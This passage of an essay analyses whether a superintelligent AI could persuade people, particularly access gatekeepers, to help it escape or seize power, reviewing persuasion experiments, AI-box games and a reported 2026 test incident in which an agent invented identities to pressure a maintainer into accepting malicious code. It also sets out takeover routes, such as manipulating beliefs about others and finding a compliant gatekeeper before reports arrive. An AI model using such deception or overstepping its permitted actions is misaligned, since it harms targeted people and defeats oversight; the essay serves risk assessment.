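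Negotiation requires finding good trades, learning what people want, and getting them to agree. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes how Lyndon Johnson gained power in the US Senate by treating all 203 committee seats as tradable. There are 20,503 ways to swap two of those seats and about 2.7 million ways to rotate three. A computer could list them all almost instantly, but to rank them it would need to know how much each senator wanted each seat. Johnson learned this by persistently talking to senators, and he then had to get them to agree.

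A system can also influence people by changing what they think others will do. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, stresses cases in which the belief makes itself true, as when each general comes to think that all the others support a coup. In a bank run, likewise, depositors who expect everyone else to withdraw have good reason to withdraw too, even if they think the bank is sound. A system that can hold many conversations at once has an advantage, because it can tell everyone the same story before they talk to each other. But if it told each person something false about the others, it would need them not to check with one another.

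### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, places persuaders on a scale that runs from the median person, through the median professional, to the best people in each field, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics. A superhuman persuader would be above the top of this scale in several respects, but it would not need hypnosis, words that nobody could resist, or what Linch calls "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a mind as malicious code hijacks a program.

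The argument does not depend on such exploits, and the evidence for them is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation says that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of hypnosis and subliminal advertising wildly. Human reasoning has smaller flaws. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. But nudging a patient who is already considering an operation is a much smaller effect than making someone act against their strongest interests.

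A system may be able to far outperform the best human persuaders without any new technique, because different persuaders work on different people. Suppose three persuaders with very different styles each win over 30 percent of listeners, and whether a listener resists one is independent of whether they resist the others. A system that always chose the right style for the listener would win over 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. In practice, people who resist one persuader probably tend to resist others, and the system would have to know which style to use. The evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which it made messages significantly more persuasive and another in which it had only small effects.

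A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a persuader who already wins over 60 percent of people cannot double that figure. Such a persuader can become much more effective only by getting people to agree to larger requests.

Sceptics think people would resist manipulation. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. Listeners who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so people evolved "epistemic vigilance", a tendency to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have the listener's interests at heart. This would explain why propaganda and advertising generally have small effects. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, applies the idea to AI and suggests that there may be limits to how persuadable people are that no future technology would remove.

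The forum post *slightly super persuasion will do* offers another evolutionary reason for doubt. Skill at persuasion has long affected who had children, while skill at proving theorems mostly has not. Human minds may therefore already be close to their best at persuasion but far from it at mathematics. If so, machines should overtake people at mathematics much earlier than at persuasion. The post presents this as uncertain, since language models already write rather persuasively.

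Some objections to Mercier are fair. Vigilance depends on cues such as hesitation, inconsistency or a bad reputation, and a machine need not hesitate or lose track of its lies. People also rely on experts whose reasoning they can't check. But someone who knows they are talking to a far cleverer machine with unknown aims has good reason to refuse even when they can't find a flaw in its argument. How well this works depends on whether they know what they are talking to, and whether they can keep refusing when they are tired and the argument looks good.

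Binder avoids much of this dispute by considering honest persuasion. The easiest way to get people to do something is to find something that is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. A system that never lied could still be extremely persuasive if it were much better than people at finding such deals. Binder expects a sufficiently intelligent system to be well above human level at persuasion through honest means alone, and any skill at deception would add to its persuasive power.

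Johnson's earlier bargains made later ones easier. Senators who got the committee seats they wanted owed him something, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him, and what he learned from one bargain helped him arrange the next. Binder imagines an AI doing the same with far more people, and often solving their problems directly. Each person might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but anyone who turned down its help would bear all the harm of refusing and hardly slow it down.

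I think the vigilance Mercier describes offers little protection here, because it guards against bad reasons and the superintelligence would give good ones.

However, the bound applies only where the interests of the two sides overlap, and a security officer gains little from letting an unknown system loose. In its first hours, the system would also have little to trade except its own work, which people would want time to check. Johnson's rise took years. Binder suggests that rival AIs could limit any one system's share of the gains by making better offers, but that wouldn't help if a single system had pulled far ahead overnight.

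### Learning about people from text

Even if these skills can reach superhuman levels, a system might not have them in its first hour. The best-known argument that it could have them is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are one in a thousand. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second for about a month and a half, which turns out to be a picture from another universe. The next picture comes ten years later, and people spend the time between pictures working out that universe's physics from very little data.

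Much later, the pictures show slow-witted beings trying to teach humanity their word for "rock". Human psychologists work out how these aliens must think, and people pretend to be stupid while they plan how to talk their way out. Humanity needs thirty minutes of the aliens' time to learn their psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. It has its own nanotechnology in the aliens' world three days after first contact, which is half a billion years for humanity.

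Yudkowsky argues that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, because each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he thinks human scientists are nowhere near that limit, and that a much better reasoner could learn far more from the same observations. An AI trained on human writing would also start with vastly more data than a few pictures, including novels, letters, court records and con artists' memoirs.

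The story's timing depends on a speed ratio of about 60 billion to one (half a billion years in three days), which is some 60,000 times the advantage that Vinge gave his prisoner. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, the same plan would take about 500 years of the aliens' time. A real system might need far less thought than the story's humans did, since it would already know a lot about people, but the story is not evidence that hours would be enough.

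The scenario also assumes that a system can work out human psychology by pure reasoning, as it can physics. There is some reason to doubt this, because even perfect reasoning can't extract a fact from data unconnected with it. A system can't learn from reading that tonight's duty engineer has just quarrelled with a manager unless somebody wrote it down. Text is also a poor record of which attempts at persuasion worked. Published speeches seldom record which listeners changed their minds, and people who see through a fraud often just delete the email.

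A system could fill some of these gaps by practising on simulated people. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, but it had the exact rules. A system that rehearses with a simulated security officer learns what persuades the simulation, which may not persuade a real officer. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that safety tests using simulated users are only as good as those simulations. Their experiments used 10,101 real participants in Britain, the United States and India, and the results differed between countries and between subjects such as health and finance. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently predict more success. Someone who knew the tactics but had never tried them on a given audience might not know which would work.

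A machine could get the missing feedback from real conversations, and it could hold many at once. With 10,000 running in parallel, each lasting 15 minutes, it would observe 40,000 outcomes in an hour. A salesperson who speaks to ten customers a day would need about 16 years of work to observe as many. This is probably the best answer to the objection that social skill takes practice. However, the machine could learn this fast only from immediate results, such as whether someone clicks a link or agrees to a request, and not from whether they still trust it a week later. It would also need access to thousands of people, some of whom may report anything strange.

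The system might start with some practice at dealing with people. Companies train their assistants on people's ratings of replies as well as on text, and earlier versions will have talked with many users. But this is mostly practice at being helpful and agreeable, and a user's approval of an answer is weak evidence that the same user would break a rule for the assistant.

The order in which abilities arrive therefore matters. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to become superhuman at persuasion in the near future, but since METR's report on Anthropic has considered it somewhat less likely that this will happen before AI research is fully automated. If AI research is automated first, the system at the start of a takeoff would be a much better programmer than persuader. It could probably write excellent arguments and spot good bargains from its first hour, but it would have to learn how particular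 people react by dealing with them, and the people it was trying to win over could see some of its early mistakes.

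## How persuasive AI systems are now

A company that built a superintelligence would probably build it from something like today's models, so their ability to persuade people gives some idea of how persuasive it would be at first. In short text conversations, the best models already change minds more effectively than expert humans do. They have had much less visible effect outside experiments, and one likely reason is that most people never start such conversations.

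### Earlier experiments

The first experiments found AI about as persuasive as ordinary people. Linch reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of seven of them, by Hölbling and colleagues, found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. But the results varied widely. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes most of the variation to the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

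Much larger experiments followed. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI systems, tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people, covering over 700 political issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the conversations moved people's views by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages. Models that gave more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. In 2025, Lin and colleagues had AI systems argue for leading candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted voters' preferences more than conventional video advertisements do.

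It was still unclear whether AI could beat people who were good at persuasion and had a strong reason to try.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then matched them with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The two had between two and ten written exchanges, and then the participant rated the position again. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and each persuader's effect was the extra shift in agreement compared with that group.

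There were five classes of human persuaders. The random laypeople were ordinary online workers, and the selected laypeople were the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues everyone would argue about and did about eight hours of paid research. Most later returned as coached debaters, after about eight more hours with a training tool. The tool let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The top performers in every class except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

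| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters, or more than one and a half times as large. The most persuasive human in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

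Nearly half of the opponents changed sides in about a quarter of an hour, but they were volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. A security officer discussing the rules of their own job would know them well and could lose a great deal by giving in.

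### Why the AI won

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test whether length and speed explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' levels. Those systems only tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

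The researchers think the extra words mattered because they carried more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is weaker evidence than the speed test because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. Even if more claims do make an AI more persuasive, it isn't clear why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

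Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is evidence against Mercier's view that people are good at noticing when a speaker is untrustworthy, at least when the speaker is fluent and the listener has no time to check the claims.

The speed test also showed that, at equal length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a very well-prepared champion debater. There was no sign that it had found a way of changing minds that the debaters had missed. The advantage of writing more also depends on the medium, and the experiments didn't cover speech. Someone can skim a 294-word reply on a screen, but saying it on the telephone would take about two minutes, and many listeners would interrupt.

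### Getting people to act

The overnight scenario requires people to act for the system, not just agree with it. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversation could get people to donate money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had previously raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

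The AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers, but the difference was less than 15 pence, and people were giving away money they had just been given. Most of the gain came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because people may decide differently about larger donations than about fractions of a pound.

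*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which AI systems tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes the second increase as from roughly 21 percent to 40 percent.

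More surprisingly, the researchers found no significant correlation between how much the AI changed people's views and how much it got them to act. The versions that shifted opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Packing the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the techniques gained 23.7.

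Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had, so the AI was mainly getting sympathisers to do something they were already inclined to do. An engineer who wants a repair to succeed may be a sympathiser in this sense, and a short conversation might be enough to get them to open a connection. A security officer with firm instructions to keep that connection closed is much more like those who had not supported the cause, and changing their opinion would not necessarily change what they do.

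### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contest between AI and human persuaders. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

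This fading of the persuasive effect makes little difference to the first few hours of a takeover. If an engineer is persuaded to open a network connection, it hardly matters that they change their mind months later. Fading matters more for keeping power, because a system that relied on people's support would have to keep persuading them. A system that talked to the same people every day would have many chances to do so, but nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect.

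### Secrets and attachment

The AI Security Institute's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It also mentions a test in the summer in which a model tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Besides work on opinions and petitions, the Institute's researchers have done a study on getting information out of people and another on emotional attachment.

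Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes games in which 16,000 people talked to AI systems that were trying to get secret information out of them. The players had an incentive not to share the information if their partner was an AI, but Gausen reports that the AI systems were superhuman at extracting it.

This is closer to what an escaping system would need than a change of opinion about public policy. It also partly answers the objection that a system can't learn from text what nobody has written down, since the system could ask people. But people playing a game have already agreed to talk, and they lose little if they reveal something they shouldn't. A stranger who messages a night-shift engineer to ask who approves network changes has neither advantage.

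The study of attachment lasted much longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers made five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations. The warm versions told jokes, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

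At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points. As the weeks went on, people felt less understood by the AI, but they became sadder about the conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. Extreme warmth worked less well than moderate warmth.

These effects were modest and developed over weeks. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. A new system could not produce this kind of attachment within hours in people it had just met, but it might benefit from attachment that earlier models had built up. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so every day. Participants also felt fairly comfortable telling the AI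 personal things, with an average rating of 68 out of 100, whichever version they had. A manipulator could use that information even if the person felt no attachment.

### Whether people let their guard down

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less, and were persuaded more, when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought their partner was a person.

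The reason seems to be that people see little point in arguing with something they think can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many participants said an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. They therefore put less effort into defending their own view.

Some evidence suggests that people show similar deference when they ask for advice. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that 86 percent of participants in one study followed the advice of Anthropic's model Claude, and that only a small fraction acknowledged Claude's influence on their decision. The 86 percent presumably includes some people who would have made the same choice anyway.

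So just telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them much. But people have no strong reason to distrust a chatbot's opinion about morning exercise, and none of these experiments tested a much more serious warning, such as telling an engineer that the AI may be trying to escape.

### The problem of getting attention

If AI can out-argue champion debaters, we would expect political campaigns and intelligence agencies to be making good use of it. Tadepalli looked for signs that they are and found very few.

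In the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, a few campaigns used AI chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, which is close to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who did, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is a high level of engagement by the standards of the experiments. So out of every 1,000 voters targeted, about 17 replied and only two or three kept going for an hour.

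This reply rate and the petition results together give a rough idea of how much attention matters. If 10,000 people agree to a seven-minute conversation, the AI might get between 1,280 and 1,970 extra signatures. If it instead messages 10,000 strangers and 1.7 percent reply, it has only 170 conversations and gets perhaps 22 to 33 extra signatures, though the true number could be higher because people who reply to a campaign may well be more sympathetic than average. On these figures, the AI loses far more signatures by going from volunteers to strangers than it gains by being better than a human canvasser.

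Tadepalli also points to the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

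Secret influence campaigns have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, these operations used older models, and OpenAI could report only the ones it caught, so it might have missed a very successful one.

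Tadepalli attributes the gap to the attention that experiments provide and that persuaders normally have to win. Participants sign up, then read long messages from a source they have no particular reason to distrust. Their willingness to take part may also mean they don't hold their views very strongly. Outside the experiment, a canvasser has to get someone to open the door before saying anything persuasive, and most people ignore messages from strangers.

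A Chinese summary of the research, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), notes that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that all eight strategies worked fairly well once people were talking, so they suggested that the main obstacle is probably getting people to engage.

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks winning attention is harder. For example, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saves money, but much less than one would expect given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free.

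Attention is less of an obstacle for some kinds of deception. Tadepalli deliberately looked only at politics and social media, but the Institute's review mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. An employer who has advertised a job already wants to hear from applicants, so an impostor doesn't have to work to get their attention.

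### Whether today's uses fall short

The poor results outside experiments might also reflect how people use the models, and a system trying hard to get its way could do better. Linch compares two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o involving a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of arguments written by people. When researchers from Zurich secretly used the model on the live forum, it changed minds at about the 98th percentile of real users. This was the experiment in which the AI invented personal histories, which most researchers would not allow.

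The comparison isn't exact, because one test measured the quality of arguments and the other whether people changed their minds. The forum's users have also come to hear opposing arguments, so getting their attention isn't a problem. Still, the comparison suggests that an experiment that restricts the AI's behavior can underestimate what the same model could do without those restrictions.

Gausen also reports that extra training for persuasion made small, freely available models as persuasive as the leading ones, so a system that set out to become more persuasive could probably improve on today's assistants. Published experiments also tend to lag well behind the newest models.

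However, businesses already have a strong reason to find out what AI can do. A company that could sell twice as much by replacing its sales staff with AI would probably try it. Linch notes that workers in industries that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other white-collar workers do, and far less than software engineers. If AI could already do most of their job as well as a professional, they would probably use it much more.

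Overall, Linch therefore places mid-2026 models somewhere between professional persuaders and the best humans in experiments. In the rest of the world, where persuasion also includes things like long relationships and building movements, Linch places them between the average person and the average professional. These estimates seem reasonable, although they are judgements and not measurements. More capable models may well do better with people who are already listening, but writing a more persuasive text message doesn't help if nobody opens it.

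### From today's models to a superintelligence

The experiments count against one objection to the second premise, that a new system would be clumsy with people until it had practised on them. The AI systems that beat the champion debaters were general-purpose models prompted to use a lot of information. They had not been trained at length to win policy arguments against human experts. A superintelligence that had improved its programming overnight would presumably keep this ability, so in text it could start at the level of a champion debater and write extremely fast. But a secret plan would require much more knowledge of particular people than a policy argument does.

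The experiments also make it harder to believe that superhuman persuasion would come as a complete surprise. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. If he is right, people will have some time to get used to very persuasive AI before a superintelligence arrives.

It is much harder to extrapolate the results to more capable AI. One simple approach is to assume that persuasion keeps rising with the number of claims. Going from about 12 claims in a conversation to about 37 added 4.2 points. If every further tripling added the same amount, the next 4.2 points would need about 110 claims. But the AI was already writing about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as many would take 24 minutes, longer than a typical conversation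 in the experiment. Today's AI therefore has little room to increase its advantage over people in a short conversation, however fast it can think.

A superintelligence would have to gain most of its extra persuasive power in other ways. It might choose the one claim that matters to a particular person, offer something they badly want, or pose convincingly as someone they trust. Today's models can do some of this, but the contest with the debaters measured hardly any of it. So the experiments don't establish how close people are to any ceiling on persuasion, and a machine that used these methods well could be far more persuasive than the calculation suggests.

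None of the experiments asked people to do something that might get them fired or imprisoned. The most that participants gave away was a pound, an email address or a secret in a game. The finding that 48 percent of opponents changed their minds about a policy can't reliably be used to estimate how many security officers would break a rule they understood and believed in.

The failures outside the laboratory are just as hard to extrapolate to a superintelligence. The campaign chatbots messaged strangers who had no reason to answer, and a superintelligence might choose its targets and timing much better. A very low success rate could also be enough if it needed only a few helpers and they could be anyone. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, a million messages would start 17,000 conversations, though they would also give a million people the chance to notice something odd. A system that needed help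 from the engineers who run it would have little trouble getting their attention, because reading its output is part of their job.

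## Persuading the few people who control access

A superintelligence might not need to win over millions of people, which looks very hard to do within hours. The narrowest form of the third premise requires it to persuade only one gatekeeper with the right authority. This also looks like the fastest route to power, since that person could act after a single conversation.

### Why averages say little about gatekeepers

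Average effects on volunteers may overstate the danger, since a gatekeeper has much more to lose. They may also understate it, because the system doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose any one of 500 employees can open the connection, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of agreeing to do it. An experiment on 100 of them would probably record no successes, yet the chance that at least one of the 500 would agree is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

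The system would also have to find that person before anyone else raised the alarm. Say it approaches people one at a time, each agrees with probability *p*, and each person who refuses reports the approach with probability *q*. Its chance of succeeding before a report is then about

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If one refusal in ten leads to a report, the 39 percent chance of success falls to about 1 percent. A company can therefore protect itself by getting its staff to report odd requests quickly, even if it can't make them harder to persuade. At the same reporting rate, though, a persuader who could win over one person in five would have a 71 percent chance of success.

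Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to AI takeover, but hardly anyone has tested persuasion on a person whose job is to refuse. The best-known test is a game in which a human plays the AI.

### The AI-box experiments

Confinement of the kind Drexler proposed is usually called a "box". In the version Yudkowsky argued against, a sealed computer could communicate with its makers only by text. Like Vinge, Yudkowsky thought the AI would persuade someone to let it out. People often answered that they could simply keep saying no, whatever it wrote.

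In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky told a futurist mailing list in July 2002 about two tests of whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. In each, Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer who doubted that words could free it played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. Nathan Russell, who would have received $10 for keeping the AI in, let it out in March, and David McFadzean, who would have received $20, let it out in July.

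Those games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards. It lets the AI player lie, threaten or promise anything inside the story, but not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may be as illogical as they like and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, because the decision must be voluntary.

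Several of the rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release it and can't consult friends. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary machine. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed and carry on. That last rule matters here because a real gatekeeper who took a week would already have prevented a takeover within hours.

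Yudkowsky never published the conversations. In the same mailing-list thread, he explained that readers would otherwise look at the transcript and decide they wouldn't have fallen for it.

### Wins and losses

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He accepted three such games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. His full record is three wins in five, although people often mention only the first two games. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* also lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. It credits both players with wins on "many - but not all - occasions" but doesn't say how many games Corwin won.

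A player called Tuxedage has left the most detailed accounts. Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013, then reported two victories, one of them as gatekeeper, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage then lost twice as the AI, won once more, and gave the overall record as three wins and three losses. Excluding the gatekeeper game, Tuxedage won two games and lost three as the AI.

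Two other wins have fairly full accounts. pinkgothic (2015) played a kindly AI that was desperate to escape, and published the log in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describe losses for the AI player.

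| AI player | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, for $10 and $20 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, for larger stakes | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage | 2 | 3 |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 0 |
| Ra | 1 | 0 |
| Three others, including Tuxedage's opponent | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **8** |

Seven AI wins in fifteen games don't give a reliable estimate of how often gatekeepers give in, partly because gatekeeper wins may go unreported. At least two commenters on Datawitch's account said they had won as gatekeeper, and one wondered whether others had also not bothered to report such a predictable result. Tuxedage, who knew of few other AI wins at the time, called an AI victory the exception. Even if the players in Yudkowsky's five games had been a random sample, the results would be compatible with a true AI success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

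### How much the games prove

The gatekeepers were not a random sample. Yudkowsky looked for people who were confident of resisting, which should have made the games harder for the AI player to win, but those people also cared enough about AI risk to spend an evening on it. *AI in a box* raises the possibility that a gatekeeper would free the AI because a famous escape would make people take the danger seriously, an argument that would be useless to a real AI.

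Secrecy makes this hard to rule out. Hal Finney (2002) pointed out on the mailing list that outsiders couldn't tell how committed the gatekeepers had been, and suggested interviewing them in public before the game. Nobody did this for the first two games. Later games are somewhat easier to check. A third party read the log of Tuxedage's first win as the AI and confirmed that the game followed the rules. pinkgothic's log is public, but the players had to reconstruct a missing part from memory.

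The gatekeepers also knew that the AI was a person playing a role, and in the early games they could lose at most $20. Yudkowsky did worse when the stakes were higher, and the one gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game later said they had entered it trying to be indifferent to the money. In the comments on Datawitch's account, two people offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk them into releasing the AI. Anyone with a better than one in eleven chance of persuading them would make money on average by taking that bet.

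Some real stakes would favour the AI, though. A real AI could offer a gatekeeper an actual cure for their sick child, while in the game both the child and the cure are imaginary.

Yudkowsky set out to show that people who can't imagine anything that would persuade them are wrong to infer that nothing could, which is a narrower aim than establishing a success rate. The games are quite good evidence for that narrower claim. Four gatekeepers recorded their expectations. The two who held out against Tuxedage had given the AI a 2 percent chance and less than 1 percent, and both said it had been close. pinkgothic's gatekeeper said 0 percent and lost. Datawitch thought losing was impossible and also lost. If each of the four had really faced a 2 percent risk, two or more would lose about once in 400 tries. Losers may be more likely to write about their games, which makes the comparison unfair to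 gatekeepers, but it would take many unreported wins to make their confidence look justified.

Defenders of the argument add that if an ordinary person can sometimes do this in an evening, a superintelligence should do it far more reliably. Datawitch also points out that the human player faces handicaps a real AI wouldn't: the gatekeeper only has to hold out for a couple of hours, and the AI can escape only if the gatekeeper chooses to release it. This reply seems right about skill, but it leaves out the ways in which the game is easier for the AI than reality. A real gatekeeper may be able to phone a colleague or go home for the night, neither of which requires winning the argument.

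The idea of an AI confined to a box now looks rather dated. Companies routinely give their models internet access, so a system may never need anyone to release it in the sense Yudkowsky had in mind. Gatekeepers still exist, but they decide smaller things, such as whether to accept a piece of code or approve a payment.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a real AI system put pressure on one of these people while the AI Security Institute was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent signs of the same tendency.

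In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers for approval. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were unusually permissive. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of the instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, though in other runs agents misbehaved even with everything they needed. The agents did not break out of the test environment. The Institute can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or exactly when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted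 real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent's written reasoning suggests it thought the website was probably real but treated the developers it targeted as part of the test.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, thinks that talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident, since people asked a system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, is more worried that models from several developers keep choosing methods nobody authorised. Both seem to be right. The agent was pursuing an assigned task rather than power, but that would have made little difference to the maintainer.

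The incident is limited evidence for the gatekeeper argument, since it involved one attempt and one refusal, by a system well short of superintelligence. It shows that an AI can decide on its own to target the person whose approval it needs. It also shows that ordinary caution can work, although the Institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

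The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on the 28th. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, because the Institute was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents. An hour is a fast response, but it would not help against a system that had finished acting before the alert came.

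### Harder gatekeepers

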